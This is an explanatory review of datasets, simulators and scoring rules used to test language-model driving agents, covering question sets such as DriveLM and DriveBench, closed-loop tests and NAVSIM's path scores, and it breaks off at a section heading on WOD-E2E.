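# Driving datasets and simulators for testing language-model driving agents, and what their scores say about road safety

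## What a language-model driving agent is and what kinds of test exist

A language-model driving agent is a program in which a large language model helps decide how a car moves. Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn a good deal of general knowledge from enormous amounts of text, and researchers hope this knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck about to lose its load. A human driver keeps a distance out of common sense, while a system that only imitates recorded driving needs many similar recordings to learn to do the same.

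Researchers mostly test this hope away from real roads. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls real-world testing costly, potentially unsafe and hard to scale. *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) says strict rules on public roads also limit data collection there. Companies run their own tests, but outsiders cannot check them. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left out proprietary systems whose makers had published too little detail for a comparison. For EMMA, a driving model from the robotaxi company Waymo, it lists offline evidence and a paper, but no public code. A public benchmark is a fixed set of driving situations with a published scoring rule. Anyone can rerun it and dispute the result, and outsiders have found many of these tests' weaknesses this way.

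### Four kinds of agent

Suppose a language-model agent is driving a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A truck has stopped in its lane, 40 metres ahead. Another car follows close behind, and the lane to the left has some traffic. The agent's input and required output at this moment depend on how its developers built it.

The simplest design uses a text-only language model. In DiLu, a small program turns the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles into a written description. The system adds similar situations from a memory of past drives and passes everything to the model. The model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lane, which another program carries out in a simulated motorway. Because the description already includes the nearby vehicles, the agent never has to find them in an image, so a good result is evidence of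 the model's reasoning but not of its ability to interpret images.

A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, and answers in text. In DriveVLM-Dual, a VLM describes the scene, analyses it and proposes a rough plan, and a conventional planner without a language model refines that plan at high frequency. The VLM is too slow to do this refinement itself. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports that a car's control loop must complete each cycle within roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one VLM call on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 to 30 metres during that call, and the truck is only 40 metres away. In Senna, as described in *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), the VLM instead picks one decision from a fixed set and the planner turns it into a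 path. With either design, an evaluator who sees the car stop in time cannot tell from that alone whether the VLM or the planner was responsible.

Developers can also train a VLM further to output driving actions or a planned path itself, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). SimLingo, a much-studied example, takes the image from a single front camera, writes a few words of reasoning and then outputs waypoints, the points the car should pass through next (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *BLUE*). It can also output waypoints without writing the reasoning first. Researchers use the term VLA loosely. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls designs like SimLingo "end-to-end VLA" and also counts a VLM that guides a separate driving module as a "dual-system VLA".

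The newest approach gives software tools to a general-purpose model that has no special training for driving. In *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-Max and eight other models drive simulated cars in city traffic by calling functions that set a target speed, brake, change lane or turn at a junction. The simulation keeps running in steps of a tenth of a second between a model's decisions, and the model can schedule when it next checks the road. If it sets a target speed before a truck comes into view, that target stays in force until the model issues another command. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) connected such models to a real Toyota Corolla.

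### Recordings and simulators

A driving dataset is a collection of labelled recordings. The recordings contain camera images, the path the human driver took and often laser measurements of distance (LiDAR). The labels mark what is in the scene, for example with flat boxes around objects in the image, three-dimensional boxes that also give position and orientation, or a class for every pixel. In *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found all three label types in fewer than a tenth of the datasets they surveyed. Guan and colleagues point out that turning a dataset into a test also requires deciding what the agent receives, what it must output, which situations count, how to score them and how to compare the results.

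A simulator is a program that computes what happens next. If *s* stands for the state of the scene (where everything is and how fast it moves) and *a* for the ego vehicle's action, the simulator supplies a rule *f* such that the next state is *f*(*s*, *a*). The ego vehicle is the car that the tested agent drives. In AETHER, the simulator of Li and colleagues, one round goes as follows:

1. The simulator renders the camera images and LiDAR measurements that the ego vehicle would get in the current state.
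2. The agent returns a planned path.
3. A tracking program moves the ego vehicle along that path.
4. The other road users move, taking the ego vehicle's new position into account.
5. The result is the new state, and the round starts again.

A recording of the stopped truck shows only what happened when the human driver braked. A simulator can also produce the view from a car that failed to brake. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, includes both recorded and simulated scenes. Agents can drive through its scenes in CARLA, a widely used simulator, but not through its real motorway sequences, which are logged sensor data.

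### Open-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the agent works on recorded data, and its output never changes what it sees next. For example, the evaluator may show the agent a frame with a truck blocking the lane, then ask what is in the way and what the car should do. A right answer suggests that the model recognised the truck or guessed well, but it doesn't show whether the car would have slowed down.

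The evaluator can also ask for a path over the next few seconds and measure how far it lies from the one the human driver took, a distance called the displacement error. Suppose the human brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops after 28 metres, 12 metres short of the truck. An invented agent brakes just as the human did, except that it always plans to start a tenth of a second from now. Its plan is about 0.4 metres off after one second and 1.2 metres off after three. The error stays that small on every frame because the recording puts the car back in the human's position before each new plan. If the same agent actually drives and replans every tenth of a second, each new plan postpones the braking again, so the car never brakes and hits the truck at 54 km/h. No real planner is this simple, but *CriticalScenes* (2026) warns more generally that a path that looks reasonable next to the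 recording may behave differently when the agent replans repeatedly.

Displacement error can also give good driving a bad score. If the human driver stayed in the lane and braked, an agent that moves smoothly into a gap in the left lane has also chosen a good solution, but its score worsens with every metre between its position and the human's.

Ego status makes open-loop results even harder to interpret. The term covers the ego vehicle's own speed, acceleration and navigation command, which many agents receive as numbers. Once the recorded driver has begun to brake, a model can predict the path from these numbers without using the images. If the car is slowing at 4 metres per second squared, simply continuing that trend produces a path that ends behind the truck. Guan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that open-loop tests allow this shortcut. A real car measures its own speed,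 so it is reasonable to supply it, but an evaluator who wants to learn whether the agent uses the images should also test it without the numbers.

### Closed-loop tests and the other traffic

In a closed-loop test, each action changes the car's position and therefore the agent's next input. If the agent brakes late for a truck, the next image shows the truck closer than any human driver let it come, and the test measures whether the agent recovers. However, more things besides the agent affect the score. Guan and colleagues mention the controller that turns a path into steering, the simulator's physics, and chance events in the scenario.

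Test results also depend on how the other cars are controlled. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the agent brakes for the stopped truck a little earlier than the human did, the car behind carries on as recorded and can easily drive into it. Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In AETHER, each vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, and then a car-following rule makes it brake.

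Li and colleagues ran four driving agents, none of them built on a language model, through the same 656 episodes with log replay and with reactive traffic. Collisions that were not the agent's fault occurred in 195 episodes with log replay, nearly all of them rear-end collisions, and in 9 with reactive traffic. Hard braking explains few of these crashes, since only 6% came after the agent had braked at more than 4 metres per second squared. Episodes with a collision that was the agent's fault rose from 113 with log replay to 139 with reactive traffic. In their abstract, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that replay under-counts such collisions, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the four agents ranked the same in both modes. An evaluator who has only log replay can therefore still learn something by counting at-fault collisions separately.

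One reason to test with replay is that, with reactive traffic, the score also depends on the model that drives the other vehicles. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) therefore uses reactive traffic for training but replay for testing. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes a similar choice and notes that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. Many of them set a car's acceleration by a simple rule based on its desired speed and the time gap to the car in front, which is why *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule with behaviour learned from data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. For the truck, this matters most if the agent tries to change lane, because its success then depends on how readily the simulated drivers on the left make room.

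Published labels for these tests are unreliable. *nuPlan-R* classifies the benchmark NAVSIM as closed-loop with traffic that does not react, while *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) places it within an open-loop framework. It is better to check whether the agent's last action changed its next input and whether the other cars could respond.

### Writing down the claim

Before choosing a test, the evaluator should write down the claim it is meant to support. Guan and colleagues write that "the unit of comparison should be the claim, not the model name." For the truck, a usable claim might be that the agent, given one front camera and its own speed, gets past or stops behind a stationary vehicle in daylight at up to 54 km/h, without an at-fault collision, in at least 95 of 100 simulated runs. Question answering and displacement error would not be sufficient evidence for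 this claim. Testing it requires a closed loop and repeated runs, and the evaluator has to decide how the car behind will act.

The claim also needs a definition of "the agent". When Wen and colleagues ran DiLu with nothing in its memory, the median run lasted fewer than 5 of 30 decision steps before a collision. With 40 stored experiences, the median was above 25. The language model was the same in both cases, so whether a claim about "the model" was true would have depended on the contents of the memory. It can also depend on the prompt, the tools, the controller and any planner that works alongside the model.

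Guan and colleagues set out which kinds of test support which conclusions. The table below applies the same idea to five common claims about driving agents.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What it asks at the stopped truck | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the scene | Questions about recorded drives | What is blocking the lane, and what should the car do? | Whether the car would act on the answer |
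| Plans a sensible path | Scoring of planned paths on recorded drives | Does the path stop short of the truck or go safely round it? | Recovery from the agent's own errors |
| Can drive a route | Closed-loop simulation over whole routes | Does the car get past the truck and reach its destination? | Whether real images and real drivers would give the same result |
| Reacts to danger | Closed-loop simulation of safety-critical scenarios | Does the car avoid a crash if the truck comes into view late? | How often such situations occur, and how the car drives the rest of the time |
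| Is safe on public roads | Evidence from real driving, together with simulation and a structured safety argument | How often do encounters with stopped vehicles end in a crash? | Roads, weather and software versions outside the evidence |

An agent that succeeds at the level in one row may still fail at a higher level. For example, an agent that halts behind the truck and stays there until the simulation ends has reacted to the danger but failed to drive the route. An open-loop test would not show the conflict between these two aims because, as *WorkIng* points out, the recording fixes how far along the road the car gets.

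## Testing scene understanding with questions about recorded drives

Questions about recorded drives are an easy way to test whether a VLM can tell what is happening on the road, because they need no simulator. However, a model can score well by guessing well, and free-text answers are often scored incorrectly.

### From labelled frames to questions

In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a question set that several later tests reuse. They started from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving recorded with six cameras around the car, with objects already labeled. They chose key frames from the video clips, picked the important objects in each, and collected questions and answers about them. A program derived some of the perception answers from the existing labels, and human annotators wrote the rest, using question templates from five experts. Checkers inspected a tenth of each batch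 and sent the whole batch back if too many answers were poor.

The nuScenes part of DriveLM has 4,871 frames with about 91 questions each, or roughly 440,000 question-answer pairs in total. The questions are split almost evenly between perception, prediction and planning. If a truck is stopped in the lane, a perception question might be "How is the truck moving?", a prediction question might be "Will the truck be in the ego vehicle's path?", and a planning question might be "Which actions could lead to a collision with the truck?" The model also answers a behaviour question by choosing one of five speed classes and one of five steering classes.

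The questions form a graph, in which an arrow from one question to another means that the first answer helps with the second. The model can receive its own earlier answers as context, so if it has wrongly answered that a truck is moving, it may use that mistake when it answers the planning question. Sima and colleagues wanted to imitate the way people reason in steps. On nuScenes frames, the context lowered the accuracy of their own fine-tuned model in choosing the right behaviour class from 61% to 57%. On frames from Waymo's dataset, which has a different camera arrangement, it raised accuracy from 36% to 40%.

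DriveLM was an influential early test of this kind. OpenDriveLab, the research group behind the dataset, received 978 submissions from 152 teams for a 2024 challenge based on it. Two other early datasets show what DriveLM added. BDD-X (2018) pairs driving scenes with short explanations of what the car is doing and why, for example that it changes lane because the lane is clear, but has no separate questions about other road users. nuScenes-QA (2024) has about 460,000 questions, all generated from labels by fixed rules. This makes it large and easy to score, but it covers only perception.

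Newer question sets test narrower abilities. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced VLADBench, which replaces the usual broad categories with 29 tasks in five domains, so a low score points to a more specific weakness. VLADBench also puts more emphasis on moving elements of the scene, but it does not yet test whether a model can combine several camera views.

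Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, wanted to connect what a model sees with what it decides. They wrote 6,650 questions about front-camera images from nuScenes and two other datasets. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, scored 67% on identifying the object that matters most for the decision, 57% on choosing the best action, and 46% on spotting special circumstances such as roadworks or an accident.

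### Scoring the answers

With multiple choice, a program checks whether the model picked the right option. This is objective, but a single letter gives no hint of why a model failed. Tang and colleagues therefore ask for reasoning too, while scoring only the final choice. They trained a small model to sort the faults in the reasoning into nine types, such as overlooking a turn signal or inventing an object. (Whether such reasoning actually governs a driving agent's actions needs a separate test.)

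Free-text answers are harder to score, and older methods compare their wording with a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. CIDEr also counts shared sequences but gives more weight to distinctive ones. Researchers developed these measures for tasks like translation and summarisation, where sharing words with a good reference is a reasonable sign of quality.

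In driving, one word can reverse the meaning. Suppose the reference answer for the stopped truck is "The ego vehicle should slow down and stop behind the truck." One model answers "Brake and stop." Another mistakes the truck for a moving one and answers "The ego vehicle should speed up and follow the truck." A common form of ROUGE-L doubles the number of words in the longest shared series and divides by the total number of words in the two texts:

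- The short, correct answer shares two words with the reference ("and stop"), so it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 11) = 0.29.
- The long, wrong answer shares seven ("the ego vehicle should", "and", "the truck"), so it scores 2 × 7 / (10 + 11) = 0.67.

The answer that would cause a crash gets more than twice the score. Fine-tuning can unintentionally raise scores through the same weakness. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that a model fine-tuned on DriveLM easily beat all others on ROUGE-L, but GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL scored higher than it when a language model judged the answers. They concluded that fine-tuning had mainly taught the model the dataset's way of phrasing answers.

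A language model judging answers can treat "brake" and "slow down" as nearly the same, but the quality of its ratings depends on its instructions. *Prune2Drive* (2025), a paper on making driving VLMs faster, prints the prompt it used for DriveLM. Under this prompt, ChatGPT rates an answer out of 100 by its closeness to the correct one, using precise values "like 62, 78, 41". The prompt doesn't explain which errors are serious. This rating makes up 40% of DriveLM's composite score. Word overlap, multiple-choice accuracy and the position of detected objects count for 20% each, so the two parts that compare texts, the ChatGPT rating and word overlap, make up 60% of the total.

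The detailed criteria that Xie and colleagues gave their judge caused a different problem. In multiple-choice perception questions, the right option earns 50 of 100 points and the explanation earns up to 50, so a correct answer without an explanation can score no higher than a wrong one with an excellent explanation. Human participants, who only ticked an option, were right 93.3% of the time but scored 47.7. GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time and scored 35.4. The humans' lead was 34 percentage points in accuracy but only 12 points on the judge's scale.

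### DriveBench: the same questions without the images

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test whether models' answers depend on the images at all. They took 200 DriveLM frames, each with six camera views, and 1,261 questions about them. They degraded the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens, camera failure, motion blur and compression errors. The clean and degraded versions total 19,200 camera images. In a seventeenth setting, the model received only black images, so all its information came from the text.

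The full DriveBench benchmark has 20,498 questions about 200 distinct traffic scenes, but more than 19,000 of the questions are versions that mention the image damage or ask about it. Xie and colleagues left out many frames that GPT-4o had misread because of hidden objects, faint turn signals or the need for several frames, so the benchmark tests relatively clear scenes.

Xie and colleagues tested 12 VLMs: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models fine-tuned for driving. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but they are still useful for assessing the questions. The table shows accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions about how a given object is moving, for the seven models they compared with and without images.

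| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without seeing the scene. The wording helps explain this, because each question includes the camera and the object's position in the image. An object near the centre of the front camera's view is probably a car in the same lane, and such a car is probably going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time and scored 50%.

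The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points, which could mean that they had been using the images. But the larger Qwen2-VL and Phi-3 fell below the 33% expected from random choice among three options, so they may often have declined to choose. When a car's cameras have failed, declining is better than guessing confidently, and a benchmark that counts it as an ordinary error encourages models to guess.

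The judge's scores for free-text answers did not reveal the problem either. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 on average with degraded images and 73.2 with black ones. In one example, the larger Qwen2-VL had to name the objects that the ego vehicle should notice first. With the images, it described three parked vehicles and scored 58. With black images, it invented a white car, a black car and a building, for which Xie and colleagues report a score of 81. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, received only text. A stronger judge may apply the criteria better, but it cannot check details that the reference answer leaves out unless it gets the image or a full description of the scene.

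The original DriveLM questions were even easier to guess because their answers were unbalanced, with "going ahead" correct for about 79% of the behaviour questions. A DriveLM model trained on such data scored 95.6% on the original multiple-choice perception questions. It still scored 90.7% when Xie and colleagues set its visual features to zero, but only 64.9% with black images, so the result also depends on how an evaluator removes the visual information. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but LLaVA-1.5's result shows that "going ahead" was still correct for half of the perception questions.

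Xie and colleagues also tried mentioning the image damage in the question. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by 4 to 14 points for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, and models more often replied that they could not tell how the object was moving. The researchers take this as evidence that the models can recognise a bad image but seldom say so unless prompted. But the wording itself may have encouraged caution, since mentioning a camera failure suggests that the image is unreliable.

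### DriveHierarchy: the same models answer and then drive

DriveBench leaves open whether models that answer better also drive better. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests this by questioning 15 open VLMs and then having the same models drive in 100 simulated scenarios.

The reported version has 14,000 questions about 31,945 frames from several public datasets. Its tasks are divided into three levels. Eight tasks concern the current scene, such as counting vehicles or estimating a distance. Four require the model to combine information from several cameras, moments or objects, for example to count the different vehicles that appear within five seconds. In the last two, the model must predict what a road user will do next and put a set of frames in the right order.

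Fixed formulas score nearly all the answers. They avoid a judge's inconsistency but can miss differences that matter for safety. A distance estimate that is off by a factor of two gets about half the points. If a truck is 40 metres ahead, "20 metres" and "80 metres" score the same, although only the estimate of 80 metres would make the car brake too late.

Qwen2.5-VL (72B) scored highest on the questions, with 54.5 out of 100, almost five points ahead of the next model. Most of this lead comes from one task, in which the model must give the pixel coordinates of a box around an object. Qwen2.5-VL scored 67 on this task and a fine-tuned relative scored 63, while all the others scored below 6. Many of the others may have recognised the object but written the coordinates in a different format. Fine-tuning on this task alone raised Qwen3-VL (8B)'s score from 1 to about 80, which fits that explanation.

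The driving test combines CARLA with a second program that controls the surrounding traffic. The scenarios include crossing pedestrians, sudden braking, merging and roundabouts. Four times per simulated second, the model receives a front-camera image, a view of the route from above, the car's speed and the next points on the route. It must return a steering value and a target speed, which a simple controller turns into throttle and brake commands.

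Gemma 3 (27B) drove best, scoring 12.6 out of 100. Qwen2.5-VL (72B) followed with 9.4, and seven of the 15 models scored below 1. One of those, a small model fine-tuned on DriveLM, scored 0.02.

Part of this comes from the scoring rule, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a safety factor and an efficiency factor, both between 0 and 1. A collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.2 and ends the run, while hitting a pedestrian reduces the score to zero. Suppose a car covers 40% of its route, spends a tenth of the time off the road, has an efficiency of 0.9 and then hits a truck. Its score is 40 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 6.5.

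The interface adds to the difficulty because general-purpose VLMs have little practice in choosing steering values, and at 15 metres per second the car covers almost 4 metres between decisions. The run ends if the car stays off the road for more than 1.5 seconds. The prompt also includes instructions to reach the destination in minimum time and not to "crawl or wait" without a reason. The same model might do much better if it chose manoeuvres and left the steering to a planner. The results include neither a human driver nor a simple rule-based controller, so it's hard to say how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to the set-up.

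The ranking of the models is more informative than the absolute scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between question answering and driving was 0.66 for tasks about the current scene, 0.60 for those that combine views or moments, and 0.42 for those about what happens next. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 models. A rough 95% interval for the 0.66 runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and the one for the 0.42 includes zero. Models that perceive the scene better tend to drive better, but there are large exceptions. Gemma 3 (12B) and MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 46.3 and 45.5 on the questions, but 0.7 and 5.4 on driving.

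Tang and colleagues found a much weaker link between perception and decision scores when they compared tasks within each model instead of across models. Most correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The two findings are compatible because a model with better perception may be better at most things, even if whether it recognises the truck in a particular image is a poor predictor of whether it will choose to brake there.

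*DriveHierarchy* also tested whether training on questions improves driving, by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL (8B) on the question types where it was furthest behind the best model, without using any of the driving scenarios. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 4.9 with training on distances and object positions, to 5.2 with training on multi-camera counting and spatial relations, and to 4.6 with training on prediction. Training on all of these together raised it to 8.0.

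This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations are, but the reason for the improvement is unclear. The three separate gains are very similar even though the questions differ. Training on counting and spatial relations made the model 20 points worse at predicting other road users, yet it still drove better. Perhaps any practice with driving images and short, strictly formatted answers would have helped. Fine-tuning a comparison model on unrelated questions in the same format could test this. The training results come from only one base model, with a single run reported for each, so small differences should not count for much.

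### Controls to add

An evaluator who uses a question set should run it again with the same text but without the images. The difference between the two scores shows how much the images contribute. On DriveBench's motion questions, GPT-4o scored half a point lower with the images than without them. The evaluator should also offer "cannot tell" as an option, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and report whether the model received black images, no images or empty visual features in the second run.

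Tang and colleagues tested whether models react only to the general look of a scene, which a run without images can't detect. They assembled 60 pairs of nearly identical images and counted how often a model chose the right action in both. If a model is right 50% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get both right in about 25% of pairs. Almost all models got both right less often than their own accuracy would predict, though the shortfall was statistically significant only for some.

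The most-frequent-answer baseline is the score of a program that always gives the most common right answer to each type of question. It takes a few minutes to compute. On DriveBench's motion questions, the program scores 50%, which makes GPT-4o's 59% much less impressive than a comparison with random choice would suggest. With 200 questions, the margin of error is also about 7 points either way. Tang and colleagues found that average scores were higher in dangerous scenes than on the whole set, which they attribute to the larger models' better use of visible hazards. Braking may also be the right answer more often in those scenes, so the baseline is worth computing separately for them.

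A human baseline shows how much of the test is answerable. Participants should see the same frames and question text as the model and answer in the same form, so that a judge doesn't mark them down for brevity. In DriveBench, people scored 93.3% on how an object was moving but only 69.5% on the ego vehicle's future speed and steering, which often can't be determined from a single frame. Xie and colleagues used only 15 of the 200 frames for this comparison, too few to estimate human performance precisely.

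## Scoring a planned path on recorded drives

An agent that answers questions about a scene correctly may still plan a bad path, so researchers also score the path itself. The oldest tests use displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Newer tests run the plan in a short simulation or compare it with several paths that trained raters have scored.

### Distance from the human driver's path

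Researchers long ranked planners by displacement error on nuScenes, the city-driving dataset that DriveLM also uses. A common version averages the error at one, two and three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed that a planner could do well on this measure with Ego-MLP, a small neural network that receives ego status but no images. The table compares it with a rule that keeps going straight at the current speed, and with UniAD and VAD, two camera-based planners that contain no language model.

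| Planner | Input | Average error | Hits another road user | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Ego status | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Ego status | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

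The camera planners matched the blind network only when they also received ego status. One reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and when it does, continuing its current motion is nearly always right. When Li, Yu and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans got only slightly worse. When they changed the speed it received, its plans changed a lot.

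They added the last column because neither of the usual measures penalises a plan for leaving the road. It shows a weakness of Ego-MLP, at least compared with UniAD, that the displacement error does not show.

VLA papers still report displacement error on nuScenes. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran several published driving VLAs in *GWMDriveVLA* and measured an error of 0.35 m for OpenDriveVLA, which takes images from six cameras. Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images, has the same score. The two evaluations may differ in detail, so the exact tie means little, but a score of 0.35 m is not evidence that a VLA has used its cameras.

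Harder scenes would make the ego-status shortcut less useful, but they would not fix the flaws in displacement error. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a research group involved in several driving benchmarks, gives the example of a drive recorded at 100 km/h. In one plan, the car stays in its lane but travels at 70 km/h, so it falls 8.33 metres further behind the recording every second. The published error is consistent with a plan that has a point every half second for four seconds. Those points are on average 2.25 seconds ahead, so the average distance from the recording is 2.25 × 8.33 = 18.75 metres. In the other plan, the car keeps its speed but gradually swerves 1.8 metres to the right and leaves the road. Its average distance from the recording is only 0.90 metres, so its displacement error is about twenty times better than that of the plan that slows down.

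### NAVSIM: driving out the plan for four seconds

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) scores a plan with a short simulation of where it would lead, instead of by its distance from the recorded path. The scenes come from nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). Software labelled the other road users and the traffic lights. Camera and LiDAR data are public for 120 of these hours.

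Most of the recorded driving is uneventful. A car that kept its speed and direction would score 79 out of 100 on it, against 91 for the human driver. Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which this rule scored above 80. They also removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, to get rid of faulty labels. On the 12,146 remaining test scenes, known as navtest, the rule scores 20.6 and the human 94.8.

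Each scene runs as follows:

1. The agent receives one real frame, with up to eight camera images, LiDAR and ego status. It may also use three earlier frames, which reach back 1.5 seconds.
2. It returns a path for the next four seconds.
3. A control program steers a simulated car along this path on a flat map, in steps of a tenth of a second. The agent gets no new images and can't change its plan.
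4. The other road users repeat their recorded movements (log replay).
5. A program scores the result and averages the scores of all scenes.

The score of one scene, the PDMS, combines five parts, each between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

- NC stands for no at-fault collision. It is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist through its own fault, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Being hit while standing still does not count, nor do certain rear-end collisions.
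- DAC stands for drivable area compliance and is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- TTC stands for time to collision. At each step, the program projects the car forward at its current speed and direction. If it would hit something within a set time, TTC is 0.
- EP stands for ego progress. It is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover. PDM-Closed knows the exact position of everything.
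- C stands for comfort and depends on limits for acceleration and for how abruptly it changes.

One plan for the stopped truck brakes in good time and covers 80% of the reference distance, so it scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. A second plan covers the same distance but approaches the truck too fast before stopping, so it gets nothing for TTC and scores (0 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.50. A third goes around the truck over the grass, which makes DAC, and therefore the whole score, zero. In the KE:SAI example, a simplified version of this score gives the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car 0, which ranks them correctly.

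The agent plans only once, so it never has to deal with the results of its own errors. The hypothetical agent that keeps postponing its braking would score well on NAVSIM, because each of its plans, if carried out to the end, stops short of the truck.

The human driver scores 94.8, with perfect marks for collisions, road keeping and time to collision (TTC). The perfect marks follow from the selection of scenes. The filter removed scenes where the human scored below 80, and a failure in any of the three would bring the score below that (a failed TTC alone leaves at most 58). Nearly all the missing points come from progress, where the human reaches 87.5% of the reference distance, so 94.8 is not a ceiling for safe driving.

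A planner can therefore score higher than the human driver by driving further. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a score of 95.5 for a camera-based planner that learned without human demonstrations. Its progress is 96.9%, but its NC of 98.9 means it caused a collision in at least 1.1% of scenes, or more than 130 scenes. It also failed the time-to-collision check in 7.8% of scenes.

### Version 2: starting from somewhere else

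Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to test how well agents recover from errors without running a full simulation. Their NAVSIM version 2 has two stages. In the first, the agent plans from a real frame as before, but other vehicles now react according to a simple car-following rule. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

For the second stage, Cao and colleagues used a neural reconstruction, a 3D model learned from the recording, to render in advance what the cameras would have seen four seconds later from other positions. Each real frame has about 12 of these views, placed at 5-metre intervals along the road and up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The agent makes a new four-second plan from each view, and the views closest to the end of its first plan count most. For example, if only two views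 count, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the plans made from them score 1 and 0, the second stage yields 0.7. If the first plan scored 0.9, the total is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Both stages use an extended score, which *DriveWLA* (2026) and *SimWAM* (2026) write out as:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC falls if the car drives against the direction of its lane, and TLC is 0 if it runs a red light. LK measures whether the car keeps to its lane, HC whether the plan continues the earlier motion smoothly, and EC whether successive plans agree. The agent loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. This avoids penalizing an agent that briefly crosses into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues admit that it can also hide real mistakes, because human driving is not always safe.

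The shifted views are much harder for camera-based planners. One planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the real first-stage frames, 61.0 on rendered copies of them, and 44.2 on the shifted views. Rendering therefore lowered the score by only 1.3 points, and most of the loss came from the unfamiliar positions. In March 2026, even PDM-Closed, which has perfect knowledge of the scene, scored only 56.6 on navhard, the official two-stage test. DrivoR, a camera-based planner without a language model, scored 54.5.

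Cao and colleagues also compared 83 planners on version 2 and in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The correlation between the two scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when only a single stage was used. These planners received exact positions instead of images, so the comparison supports the scoring method but does not test the realism of the rendered views, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about real cars.

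Many papers report an EPDMS for navtest, the version 1 scenes, and leave out the second stage. Cao and colleagues discourage this because small differences in software can change the result. For example, the human driver's score on navtest is 97.9 in *EponaX* (2026) and 90.3 in *SimWAM*. The human's progress score also differs (97.8 and 87.4), but by the formula this explains only about 3 of the 7.6 points. *GeoVLDrive* (2026), which describes a small VLA with one front camera, reports 90.9 on version 2, evidently without the second stage. That is slightly above the human score in *SimWAM* and far below the one in *EponaX*.

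### WOD-E2E: rare scenes and human raters

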